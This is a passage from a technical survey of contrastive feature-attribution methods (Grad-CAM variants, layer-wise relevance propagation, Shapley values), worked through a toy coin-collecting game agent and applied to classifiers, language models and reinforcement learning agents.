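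Wang and Wang prove a related result for backpropagation. If the rule for passing values back is linear, passing back the weighted contrast at the output once gives the same map as passing back each class's value separately and then combining the maps. They also remove Grad-CAM's final clipping step, because they treat the negative areas as contrastive features.

Removing a step that discards signs, such as taking absolute values, does not guarantee a readable sign. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) made FullGrad, a gradient-based method, linear by dropping its absolute values. The contrastive maps came out negative everywhere. Areas of both colours appeared only after rescaling, so the boundary between "for" and "against" comes from the rescaling rather than the network.

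### Contrast inside backpropagation

Two methods for image classifiers build the contrast into the backward pass. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) describe a random walk from an output neuron down to the image. At each neuron, the walk moves to one of the neurons that feed it through a positive weight, with a probability proportional to that neuron's activation times the weight. The saliency map shows how likely the walk is to reach each location.

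In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues add a virtual output neuron, "non-elephant", whose incoming weights are those of "elephant" with their signs reversed. The contrastive method has four steps:

1. Pass the signal for "elephant" down one layer.
2. Pass the signal for "non-elephant" down the same layer.
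3. Subtract the second result from the first and pass the difference down through the remaining layers.
4. Set negative values in the final map to zero.

One pass through the lower layers is enough because the map is linear in the signal that enters at the top, although it is not linear in the weights, since the walk ignores negative weights.

The foil here is "not an elephant" rather than "a zebra". When the coin game is treated as a single layer, the walk for Left reaches full health 62.5% of the time and the coin on the left 37.5% of the time. "Not Left" has no positive weights, so there is nothing to subtract, and full health remains the largest entry even though all three actions share it. The method can do better in a deep network, where hidden neurons for and against "elephant" often respond to the same pixels, so their contributions cancel.

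Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, adapt the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. They found that the ordinary method gave almost the same map whichever class they asked about. In their view, this happens because the same neurons are active for every class, and only active neurons can receive relevance. Their contrastive version passes the target's score back to get a map *R*, passes the same score back from an opposing "other" class to get *R*_dual, and computes

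*R*_CLRP = max(0, *R* − *R*_dual).

Gu and colleagues build the "other" class in two ways. CLRP1 divides the target's score equally among all the remaining classes. CLRP2 reverses the sign of the target's weights in the last layer, as Zhang and colleagues do. To explain a neuron in a hidden layer, Gu and colleagues use only CLRP2, because the other neurons in that layer do not represent its opposite.

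This example applies CLRP1 to the coin game, using a rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions, as Gu and colleagues do above the first layer. Left's 8 points go back along Left's connections. For the comparison, Right and Stay receive 4 points each.

| Feature | From Left | From Right and Stay | Difference | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | 3 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
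| Full health | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin on the right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **8** | **8** | **0** | **3** |

The map no longer shows full health, but it also omits the enemy, because the rule never passes relevance along a negative weight. With the basic proportional rule, the enemy would receive a relevance of about +2.7.

Because the two maps have equal totals, CLRP can subtract them directly. Maps produced by other methods would need normalising first, and Gu and colleagues object that a single noisy pixel can set the scale. But equal totals also mean that the unclipped difference always adds up to zero, even though Left leads the average alternative by 2.5 points. CLRP is therefore better at locating distinctive features than at dividing up one action's lead over another.

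*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) builds on Grad-CAM to explain "why P, rather than Q?" for a named class Q. Its method uses the gradient of a training loss and needs no altered image. If the loss is −log *p*(Q), as is usual for classifiers, its gradient is the probability-weighted average of every option's contrast with Q. In the coin game, with Right as Q, this gives +2.5, 0, +3.5 and −4.4. These values are close to the direct contrast because Left has most of the probability.

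### Contrasts between words and between classes

A language model chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates, many of which share most of their evidence. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary map tends to emphasise the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The evidence for "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

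Yin and Neubig adapt three existing methods. In the table, *q*(*t*) and *q*(*f*) are the model's outputs for the chosen token and the foil. They take the gradient with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. The last column shows each formula applied to Left over Right, with the features in the same order as before.

| Method | What it computes for token *i* | Coin game |
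| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive gradient norm | Sum of the absolute values in the gradient of *q*(*t*) − *q*(*f*) | 3, 0, 4, 5 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | Dot product of that gradient with the embedding | +3, 0, +4, −5 |
| Contrastive erasure | Fall in *q*(*t*) when *i* is erased, minus the fall in *q*(*f*) | +3, 0, +4, −5 |

The gradient norm gives no direction, which is one reason Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study. Erasure measures an actual change in the model's output, but the model has to run again for each token.

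The results depend on whether *q* is a logit or a probability. If *q* is the agent's probability for each action, erasure gives +1.09 to the coin on the left, 0 to full health, +1.49 to the enemy and −0.22 to the coin on the right. The coin on the right had the largest effect on the score difference, but now only full health has a smaller effect. Left is already likely with that coin present, so removing it can raise Left's probability only a little.

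Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, contrast classes inside the network. Before the last layer, the network has turned the input into a vector **h**, and the logit of each class is the dot product of **h** with that class's weight vector. The difference between the logits of fact and foil is therefore the dot product of **h** with a single direction,

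**u** = **w**_fact − **w**_foil.

Projecting **h** onto **u** keeps only the part that separates the two classes. To measure a feature's effect, Jacovi and colleagues mask words in the text, or remove a concept from **h** by deleting the directions that reveal it. They then record how much the fact's share of the two-class probability falls:

δ = *p*_fact / (*p*_fact + *p*_foil) − *q*_fact / (*q*_fact + *q*_foil),

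where *p* is the probability before the change and *q* the probability after it. The two-class share depends only on the difference between the logits, and the projection leaves that difference unchanged. The projection is therefore useful for examining the representation itself, but δ comes out the same without it.

Jacovi and colleagues use δ to rank features for a fixed foil and to rank foils for a fixed feature. In the coin game, the enemy has a δ of 0.76 when the foil is Right and 0 when it is Stay, so a program could report that the enemy is a reason to choose Left over Right but not over Stay.

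They apply the second kind of ranking to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models often predict "follows" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. Removing the information about repeated words lowered the share of "follows" by 0.433 against "neither" but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". A map for "follows" alone would not show that repeated words favor it mainly over "neither".

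### Counterfactual images as baselines

The contrast can also be built into the input. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) use a generative network to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another. They train a separate network for each pair of classes, and usually discard a converted image if the classifier gives the new class a probability below 0.8. They then attribute the classifier's output for the new class to the differences between the two images. For integrated gradients, the path runs from the real image to the converted one, so pixels that are the same in both images get zero attribution.

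This comparison uses an image determined by the foil instead of an arbitrary black or grey baseline. A positive value means that the conversion at that pixel raised the new class's score. Eckstein and colleagues keep this sign for integrated gradients but take absolute values in their versions of gradient times input and Grad-CAM, so those maps show where the differences between the images affect the score, but not in which direction.

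In the coin game, one counterfactual for Right is the same state without the enemy. Right's score rises from 6 to 10, so removing the enemy is attributed +4. Another counterfactual is the state without the coin on the left. Right becomes the chosen action there, but its score stays at 6, so an attribution of that score would be zero everywhere. Eckstein and colleagues avoid this problem by using probabilities, because the probability of Right rises from 0.11 to 0.58 when the coin is removed.

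The two counterfactuals highlight different features. Neither highlights the coin on the right, which counts against the choice, because the coin is present in both states. A map from one image pair therefore explains only one change that would lead to the foil, and which change it explains depends on the generative network.

### Choosing the foil

The best foil is what the user expected, if the program can find that out. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an unstated foil covers only some of the possible alternatives, and that choosing it is not trivial.

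If the user doesn't ask about a particular alternative, a program can compare the chosen action with the runner-up or with an average of all the alternatives. The map for Left changes considerably depending on which comparison the program uses.

| Foil | Coin on the left | Full health | Enemy | Coin on the right | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, the runner-up | +3 | 0 | +4 | −5 | 2 |
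| Stay | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Equal average of Right and Stay | +3 | 0 | +2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average weighted by the softmax | +3 | 0 | +2.9 | −3.7 | 2.3 |

The runner-up is a natural default because it came closest to winning, but a map of that comparison leaves out every other alternative. Wang and Wang show a photograph of a bird whose head supported both the most likely species and the third most likely. Comparing the top species with the runner-up could not show that the head was stronger evidence for the third. The maps for the top two classes are also identical except that their signs are reversed, so the second adds nothing to the first.

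Comparing the chosen class with an equal average of the others works badly when there are many options. Suppose that, among 200 classes, a feature adds 5 points to the chosen class, 5 to its closest rival, and nothing to the other 198. The feature does nothing to separate the top two classes, yet its contrast with the equal average is 5 − 5/199, or about 4.97. Wang and Wang found that maps based on the equal average were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps on 200 bird species, and Eriksson and colleagues saw the same when they repeated the comparison.

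The softmax-weighted average gives close rivals more influence and still works with many classes. It shows why an action was chosen over its likely alternatives, which suits a first look at a decision. However, the enemy's +2.9 combines an effect of 4 compared with Right and no effect compared with Stay, and it matches no single comparison in the game. The pairwise map is more accurate for a question specifically about Right.

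### Explaining wrong answers from large language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use logit differences to find out why language models fail on standard benchmarks. They take the first token at which an answer goes wrong and attribute the difference between its logit and a better token's. They do this with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Positive attributions support the wrong token, and negative ones support the better token.

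In Tan and colleagues' method, four language models propose the first wrong token, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct answer when substituted, rather than the runner-up or a user's guess. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be the move that would have saved the game. Tan and colleagues also require the logits to differ by more than 1, since rounding alone can change them by about 0.5.

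These conditions produce clear comparisons but exclude most failures. On GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, 17% of failures had a suitable pair of tokens. The share was about 20% for instruction following and for coding, and 41% for mathematics. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that changing one token can fix.

In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas. The word "commas" had no negative attribution in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which then wrote a comma, but a clearly negative one in the larger Qwen3-4B. The researchers classified the patterns by hand and found that too little weight on relevant words was the most common on all four benchmarks. They could not explain many mathematical errors, even after tracing relevance between layers.

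Larger models also had more negative attributions overall on the instruction-following failures. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that scaling fixes the underlying problem. The result is partly expected, because the larger models usually preferred the better token, which makes the logit difference itself negative. The more informative change is in the words that stated the instruction, whose attributions went from zero or above in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones.

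The totals also need caution, because AttnLRP does not strictly preserve relevance from layer to layer. In one failure, the evidence for the better token looked substantial next to the evidence for the wrong one, yet the wrong token's logit was 5.25 higher. An input map from this method can show which words support each token without showing which token has the higher logit.

Choosing two tokens still leaves part of the question open. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for such a model has to specify five things:

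- the score it explains, such as a logit or a log probability
- what it holds fixed
- the output it explains
- the process that generates the text
- the parts of the input that can receive attribution

The last item matters because a language model reads its own earlier words as input. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". In a test on 120 questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question only 25%. He warns against concluding from this that the prompt hardly mattered. To find out which words of the prompt mattered, the method has to hold the earlier output fixed and attribute only to the prompt.

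A foil can remove some of this effect. "Le chien est" makes many adjectives likely, so if the question is why the model wrote "noir" rather than "blanc", much of the phrase's contribution should cancel. It would not cancel if the foil were a word that cannot follow "est".

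## When a contrastive attribution is well defined

When an agent chooses actions through a softmax, its action probabilities determine the difference between any two logits but do not fully determine any single logit. Two agents can therefore behave identically in every state and still have different saliency maps for the same action's logit. This is a mathematical reason to attribute the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

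### Why a single logit has no fixed map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for image classifiers. It rests on four premises:

1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.
2. That number may depend on the input. If *g* is any function of the input, a model with logits *s*(*a*) + *g*(*x*) gives the same probabilities as the original model for every input *x*.
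3. The two models have different maps for each option. The gradient of the logit for *a*, for example, changes from ∇*s*(*a*) to ∇*s*(*a*) + ∇*g*. Since *g* can be anything, so can the new map.
4. A map of the evidence for a choice should be the same for two models that always make that choice with the same probability.

The first three premises imply that the map for a single logit does not meet the requirement in the fourth. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

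The coin game shows how much the maps can change. Suppose its scores are logits, and *g* subtracts 3 if there is a coin on the left and adds 4 if there is an enemy on the right. The arrows mark the entries that change.

| Feature | Left | Right | Stay | Left over Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | +3 → 0 | 0 → −3 | 0 → −3 | +3 |
| Full health | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 → +4 | −4 → 0 | 0 → +4 | +4 |
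| Coin on the right | 0 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| **Sum** | **8 → 9** | **6 → 7** | **5 → 6** | **2** |

The new map for Left gives the coin no attribution and the enemy +4, which would suggest that the agent is drawn to enemies and ignores coins. The new map for Right doesn't show the enemy. Yet the agent still goes left 84% of the time, goes right 11% and stays 4%, and it would still prefer Right if the enemy disappeared. All three contrasts between pairs of actions are the same in both versions.

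The contrast survives because the probabilities determine it:

*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*) = log [*p*(*a*) / *p*(*b*)].

Anyone who can run the model can calculate this number for any input, including a baseline or partly masked one. Methods that use only the values or gradients of the explained output, such as occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values, therefore give both models the same contrastive map. Layer-wise relevance propagation may give them different maps, because its result also depends on how the neurons inside the network compute the output.

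The first three premises are algebra, so only the fourth is open to objection. A researcher studying the network's internals can legitimately use the map to learn what drives one logit, since the two networks compute different logits. But someone who asks why the agent went left is asking about the choice, and for that question the fourth premise is hard to reject.

Training does not determine *g* either. The usual loss function for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so the original and the shifted model have the same loss on every example. Lerma and Lucas note that this is true even of loss functions that take logits as input, because these apply a softmax internally.

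In practice, though, a large *g* is less likely than one might expect from the argument. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the option's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero across the options, so under plain gradient descent the updates to the last layer's weights do too. The average of the options' weights therefore stays at its random starting value, and training never pushes the last layer towards a large shared term. This fits the earlier finding that subtracting the average of the other classes barely changed Grad-CAM maps for 200 bird species.

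Srinivas and Fleuret explain differently why logit gradients usually look sensible. If *e* to the power of a logit is read as an unnormalised probability density over images, the logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra objective that fitted this implicit density to real images. The gradient maps became more structured and informative, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the fit worse had the opposite effect on the maps. If they are right, a logit map shows what makes an image typical of a class. That can include features that make the image equally typical of another class, which give no reason to choose one class over the other.

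### A classifier altered to mislead its heat maps

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a widely used image classifier, to exploit this freedom. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer's output grid, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This required no training and left every output probability unchanged.

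They then computed Grad-CAM maps from the logits. In a photograph of a football pitch, the original network's map for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball, but the altered network's map highlighted the top left corner. For "maze", the original map followed the lines on the grass, while the altered one stayed in the corner. The same happened with a photograph of a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities were identical for the two networks. A map of the difference between two logits would also have been identical, because the added term cancels before Grad-CAM computes the gradient.

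This is a proof of concept on a few images. The position of the highlight may also depend on the implementation. If Grad-CAM averages derivatives over each feature map, as in the earlier definition, the added term raises the weight of every feature map equally and doesn't single out the corner. Either way, the map changes without any change in the classifier's behaviour.

Further training would not remove the alteration, because changing the added term doesn't affect the loss, so no error signal reaches it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that an attacker could put an altered copy of a network in a public repository to undermine confidence in it. They also think ordinary training might produce a similar shift by accident, but they don't show an example.

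In the altered VGG19, the highlighted corner plays no part in the classification. This differs from the well-known case of a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark on the photographs, where a map that highlights the watermark correctly reveals a fault in the classifier.

### Why Q-values are different

Q-values predict reward, so shifting them changes the prediction. In Q-learning, a standard way to train an agent, the agent adjusts the Q-value of an action towards the reward it receives plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the scores in the coin game are Q-values, the original agent predicts a total reward of 8 for going left and the shifted agent predicts 9. Both go left, but at most one prediction is correct. A map for a single Q-value therefore has a definite meaning, because it shows what raises and lowers the predicted reward.

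The prediction is still a poor explanation of the choice, because the map of a Q-value mixes the state value with the advantage. Subtracting one Q-value from another removes the state value:

*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*) = *A*(*a*) − *A*(*b*).

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example that shows the problem. An agent moves on a small grid with two columns. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the goal at the top. The best action is always North, with a Q-value of 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. The features are the agent's column, *x*, and its row, *y*.

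Beechey and colleagues explain the Q-value of North in a lower square, and represent an unknown feature by averaging over the squares where the agent could be. Without any information, the expected value is 8.5. Learning the row, *y*, lowers it to 8 whether or not the column is known, so *y* gets a Shapley value of −0.5. This value is negative only because the agent is further from the goal, but a reader could take it as evidence against going north.

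Suppose an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. North then leads East by 1 point in all four squares, so both features correctly get zero in that contrast. North leads South by 2 points in an upper square, where going south takes the agent back a row, but by 1 point in a lower square, where the agent hits the wall. In a lower square, *y* still gets −0.5, but this time the value does concern the choice, because it reflects that choosing South would be a smaller mistake there than in an upper square.

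Beechey and colleagues also give a case where the map of the state value is blank. An agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and always draws, so the optimal state value is 0 in every position, and so is every attribution. In one position the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent has to block. The opponent's two marks matter here, but their attributions are still 0. The difference in value between blocking (a draw, worth 0) and not blocking (a loss, worth −1) does depend on those marks.

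The behaviour of an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action determines its scores less fully than a softmax agent's behaviour does. Doubling or cubing every score changes the contrastive map without changing which action the agent takes. For such an agent, the size of each entry in the map is meaningful only because Q-values are measured in units of reward.

### Which output to explain

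The choice of output greatly affects the attributions, even in the coin game. The table gives Shapley values for several outputs, using a state with none of the four features as the baseline.

| Explained output | Coin on the left | Full health | Enemy | Coin on the right | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value of Left | +3 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Advantage of Left | +0.83 | 0 | +1.33 | −2.17 | 0 |
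| Logit of Left, after the shift | 0 | +5 | +4 | 0 | 9 |
| Probability of Left | +0.50 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| Left minus Right | +3 | 0 | +4 | −5 | 2 |

The advantage, probability and difference maps all leave out full health and show the enemy as a reason for going left, but they weight the features differently. The probability map ranks the coin on the left above the enemy because that coin also separates Left from Stay, while the enemy matters only for the comparison with Right.

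If an agent always takes its best action, a gradient map of that action's advantage would be blank. The advantage is zero in the current state and in every nearby state where the same action is best, so its gradient is zero. The advantage map for Enduro was not blank because the network's advantage branch need not output zero for the best action. Shapley values avoid the problem because they also use states with features missing, and Left is no longer the best action in some of them.

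An action's probability doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, and it needs no foil. But it combines all the alternatives, and its gradient shrinks as the agent becomes certain. The difference between two logits avoids both problems but requires naming the foil.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things an explanation of an agent can be about. *Behaviour* is what the agent does, *outcomes* are the rewards it actually gets, and *predictions* are its estimates of those rewards. They argue that earlier work often mixed these up. In their terms, attributing a difference between logits explains behaviour, while attributing a difference between Q-values explains a prediction.

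Explaining an action's probability can give a different result from explaining the difference in Q-values, as an example from Beechey and colleagues in 2023 shows. An agent reaches a junction where turning left and turning right are equally good. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. A map of the probability of turning left correctly gives the sign a large positive value, because the agent's choice depends on the sign. The two Q-values are equal with or without the sign, so their difference is zero everywhere and cannot explain the turn.

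To explain outcomes, Beechey and colleagues hide features from the agent in one state and measure how much reward it then earns. The agent chooses each action as often as it would on average across the states that match what it can still see. In a taxi game, the passenger's location was important before the pick-up, as expected, but the destination had a negative value. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive straight there, which is a mistake before the pick-up. This method measures how useful a piece of information is to the agent, but it doesn't explain why the agent prefers one action to another when it can see every feature.

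Outcome maps and behaviour maps can also rank features differently. In one square of another grid, *x* raised the probability of the best action more than *y* did, but the two contributed equally to the reward. Knowing *x* also made the worst action more likely, which a map of the best action's probability does not show.

Beechey and colleagues calculated all these values exactly, which is feasible only for small problems. Their largest problem was a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces much of the calculation with trained models that estimate the values.

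### How weak support becomes negative

A feature can raise an option's score and still make the agent less likely to choose it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves exactly when this happens for models with a softmax, and calls such a feature a *weak positive contributor*.

Suppose the coin game also has a lantern, which adds 1 to the logit of Left, 3 to Right and nothing to Stay.

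| | Left | Right | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit without the lantern | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Effect of the lantern | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Logit with the lantern | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Probability without the lantern | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Probability with the lantern | 50% | 50% | 1% |

Judged by the logit of Left, the lantern has an attribution of +1. Judged by the probability, it has an attribution of −0.35.

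The general condition follows from the definition of the softmax. Let ξ(*b*) be the amount that the feature adds to the logit of option *b*, and *p*(*b*) the probability of *b* without the feature. Adding the feature multiplies the probability of *a* by

exp ξ(*a*) / Σ *p*(*b*) exp ξ(*b*),

where the sum includes *a* itself. The probability falls if this ratio is below 1. Moving the term for *a* to the other side turns the condition into

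exp ξ(*a*) < Σ *w*(*b*) exp ξ(*b*),

where the sum now runs over the other options only, and *w*(*b*) = *p*(*b*) / (1 − *p*(*a*)) is the probability of *b* given that the choice is not *a*. For the lantern, the left side is about 2.7 and the right side about 15.

Because of the exponentials, a feature that raises an action's score can still lower its probability by raising the score of one rival much more, even an unlikely one. For example, a feature that added 1 to the score of Left, nothing to Right and 3 to Stay would lower the probability of Left from 84% to 71%, although Stay started at only 4%.

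Cai and colleagues use the theorem to argue that an attribution map can be correct when it puts negative values on the object that the classifier has recognised, because the same part of the object may be stronger evidence for a similar class. This defends attribution methods against the common suspicion that such values mean the method is broken. The theorem does not show that any particular negative value is correct. The proof also assumes a perfect way to remove a feature, and it covers removing one feature from the complete input, which is what occlusion measures, but not the averages behind Shapley values or integrated gradients.

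The word "positive" in the name has the same weakness as any statement about a single logit. Subtracting 2 from every logit whenever the lantern is present leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the lantern's effects become −1 for Left, +1 for Right and −2 for Stay. The lantern then also counts against Left by its logit, so it no longer fits the definition. The contrasts don't change, and the lantern still favours Right over Left by 2 points and Left over Stay by 1.

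### What a linear method guarantees

In the coin game, swapping the fact and the foil reversed every sign, and contrasts added up along a chain of actions. Any method that is linear in the explained output guarantees both, so its maps for different pairs of actions fit together. For Shapley values, Beechey and colleagues list linearity among the axioms that define them. If φ(*f*) is a feature's attribution for the output *f*, then

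φ(α*f* + β*g*) = αφ(*f*) + βφ(*g*)

for any two outputs and any numbers α and β. With α = 1 and β = −1, the attribution of a contrast becomes φ(*s*(*a*)) − φ(*s*(*b*)). Swapping the two actions flips its sign, and along a chain the terms for the middle action cancel.

The chain rule prevents circular explanations. If a feature favours Left over Right and Right over Stay, it must also favour Left over Stay, by the sum of the two amounts.

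Clipping, which sets negative entries to zero, breaks the rule. The clipped map for Left over Right is 3, 0, 4, 0 (in order, for the coin on the left, full health, the enemy and the coin on the right), and the clipped map for Right over Stay is 0, 0, 0, 5. They add up to 3, 0, 4, 5, but the correct map for Left over Stay is 3, 0, 0, 0, since the enemy and the coin on the right affect neither action.

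The properties also require the same baseline for every pair. Eckstein and colleagues use a different converted image for each foil, so they don't meet this requirement. Each of their maps can be informative, but the maps are not guaranteed to agree with one another.

Contrastive attributions can fit together without being uniquely correct. Shift invariance removes one source of arbitrariness, but the attributions still depend on the choice of foil, baseline and sharing rule. In the grid example, *y* had no effect on North's lead over East but reduced its lead over South. Health can still count for or against an action depending on the baseline value it is compared with. In the game with the heavy key and the locked door, if standing still always scores 0, the lead of going forward over standing still equals the score of going forward. The key's share of that lead is therefore still −1, +2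 or +0.5 depending on the sharing rule.

### What the impossibility results imply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a user can infer from a feature's attribution about how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and "linear", which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Unlike above, "linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function.

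The theorem concerns a user who reads an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the actual input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. The proof works by changing the model away from the input. Suppose health is 60, the lead of fighting over fleeing is 20, and near this value of health the lead grows by 2 with every extra point. If health is the only feature and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal the lead at 60 minus the lead at 0. The attribution is +120 if the lead at 0 is −100, but −80 if the lead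 at 0 is 100 because the network's slope changes somewhere in between. Both networks respond identically to any small change in health from 60.

The output in this example is already a score difference, so using a contrastive attribution does not avoid the problem. A positive entry in a contrastive map from SHAP or integrated gradients does not guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the score difference.

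Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. For a simple family of one-feature models with randomly drawn coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

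The attributions can still be correct about what they measure, even though the theorem holds. In the example, −80 is the correct change in the lead when health goes from 0 to 60, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of a little more health. Gradients give that effect correctly if the change is small enough, and all these methods do so for a linear model.

The theorem also has little bearing on the removal of a whole object. It concerns changes close to the actual input and assumes that the baseline lies further away, whereas removing the enemy from the coin game means moving to the baseline itself. Occlusion measures the effect of removal directly, and the theorem does not apply to it because occlusion isn't complete. Shapley values can still mislead about removal when features interact, as the zero scores found by Létoffé and colleagues show.

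Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to any of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Questions about an agent are often simple enough to need very few runs. For example, we can test whether the enemy is why the agent did not go right by removing the enemy and comparing the two scores again.

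*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Does a score difference meet Lipton's condition?

Lipton, the philosopher whose terms "fact" and "foil" Miller adopted, also proposed a condition for a good contrastive explanation. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) describes the condition as setting the causes of the fact against the absence of corresponding causes of the foil. For example, an explanation of why the agent went left rather than right should name something that favoured Left and show that nothing comparable favoured Right.

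A score difference meets part of this condition. Full health is a cause of going left, but it supports going right just as much, so it cancels out in the difference.

The case with two coins is harder. The coin on the left gets +3, but its natural counterpart is a coin on the right, which is also present and worth more. "It went left because there was a coin there" therefore fails Lipton's condition, even though the left coin has a positive entry. The contrastive map compares the effects of one feature on two actions, whereas Lipton's condition compares two features, each with its own action, and the subtraction does not match a feature with its counterpart.

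The condition can be met by instead describing the scene as having an unguarded coin on the left and none on the right. This explanation combines the coins with the enemy, so no single entry in the map represents it. It also relies on the absence of an enemy on the left, which has an attribution of zero if the baseline has no enemy there either.

Geibinger and colleagues build a version of the condition into formal logic. For a question about a single case, their method looks for three statements:

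- a reason that is true in the actual case
- an alternative reason that would have led to the foil
- a shared context that belongs to both

The actual reason and the context together must guarantee the fact and exclude the foil. The alternative reason and the context together must guarantee the foil and exclude the fact. The method minimizes the total length of the three statements and, among equally short solutions, puts as much as it can into the shared context.

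In the coin game, with Right as the foil, this gives two solutions. In the first, the context is that there are coins on both sides, the actual reason is that there is an enemy on the right, and the alternative is that there is none. In the second, the context is that there are a coin and an enemy on the right, the actual reason is that there is a coin on the left, and the alternative is that there is none. Neither solution includes full health. The changes are the same as in the two contrastive explanations found earlier, but here the foil is explicit and the coin on the right is part of the context.

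These solutions pair each reason with its own opposite, such as the presence of an enemy with its absence. They do not pair the coin on the left with the coin on the right, so they capture only one sense of "corresponding". They also don't show how much each reason contributes, and finding them requires a logical description of when the agent takes each action, which is rarely available for a large network. The score difference is much easier to compute and shows how much each feature contributes, but someone still has to work out which causes correspond.

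## How saliency methods for reinforcement learning treat the actions not taken

Some of the best-known saliency methods for game-playing agents combine the effects on every action, and others measure only the effect on the chosen action. They don't attribute the difference between two actions' scores, although that is easy to do. What a method attributes determines whether the enemy in the coin game appears on the map at all, and whether a reader can tell that it counts against Right.

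### Squared changes over all actions

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents whose networks output a logit for each action (the *actor*) and an estimate of the state value (the *critic*). Their method blurs a small region of the current frame and records how both outputs change. They chose blur over a grey square to avoid adding artefacts, since blurring a ball only makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

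If a prime marks an output after blurring, the region gets two saliency scores:

*S*_policy = ½ Σ [*s*(*a*) − *s′*(*a*)]²

*S*_value = ½ (*V* − *V′*)²

The sum runs over all actions. Greydanus and colleagues draw the policy map in blue and the value map in red over the game screen.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the coin game, with each feature removed completely instead of blurred. The scores serve as logits for the policy map and as Q-values for the value map.

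| Feature removed | Fall in Left, Right and Stay | Policy map | Value map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | 3, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Full health | 5, 5, 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
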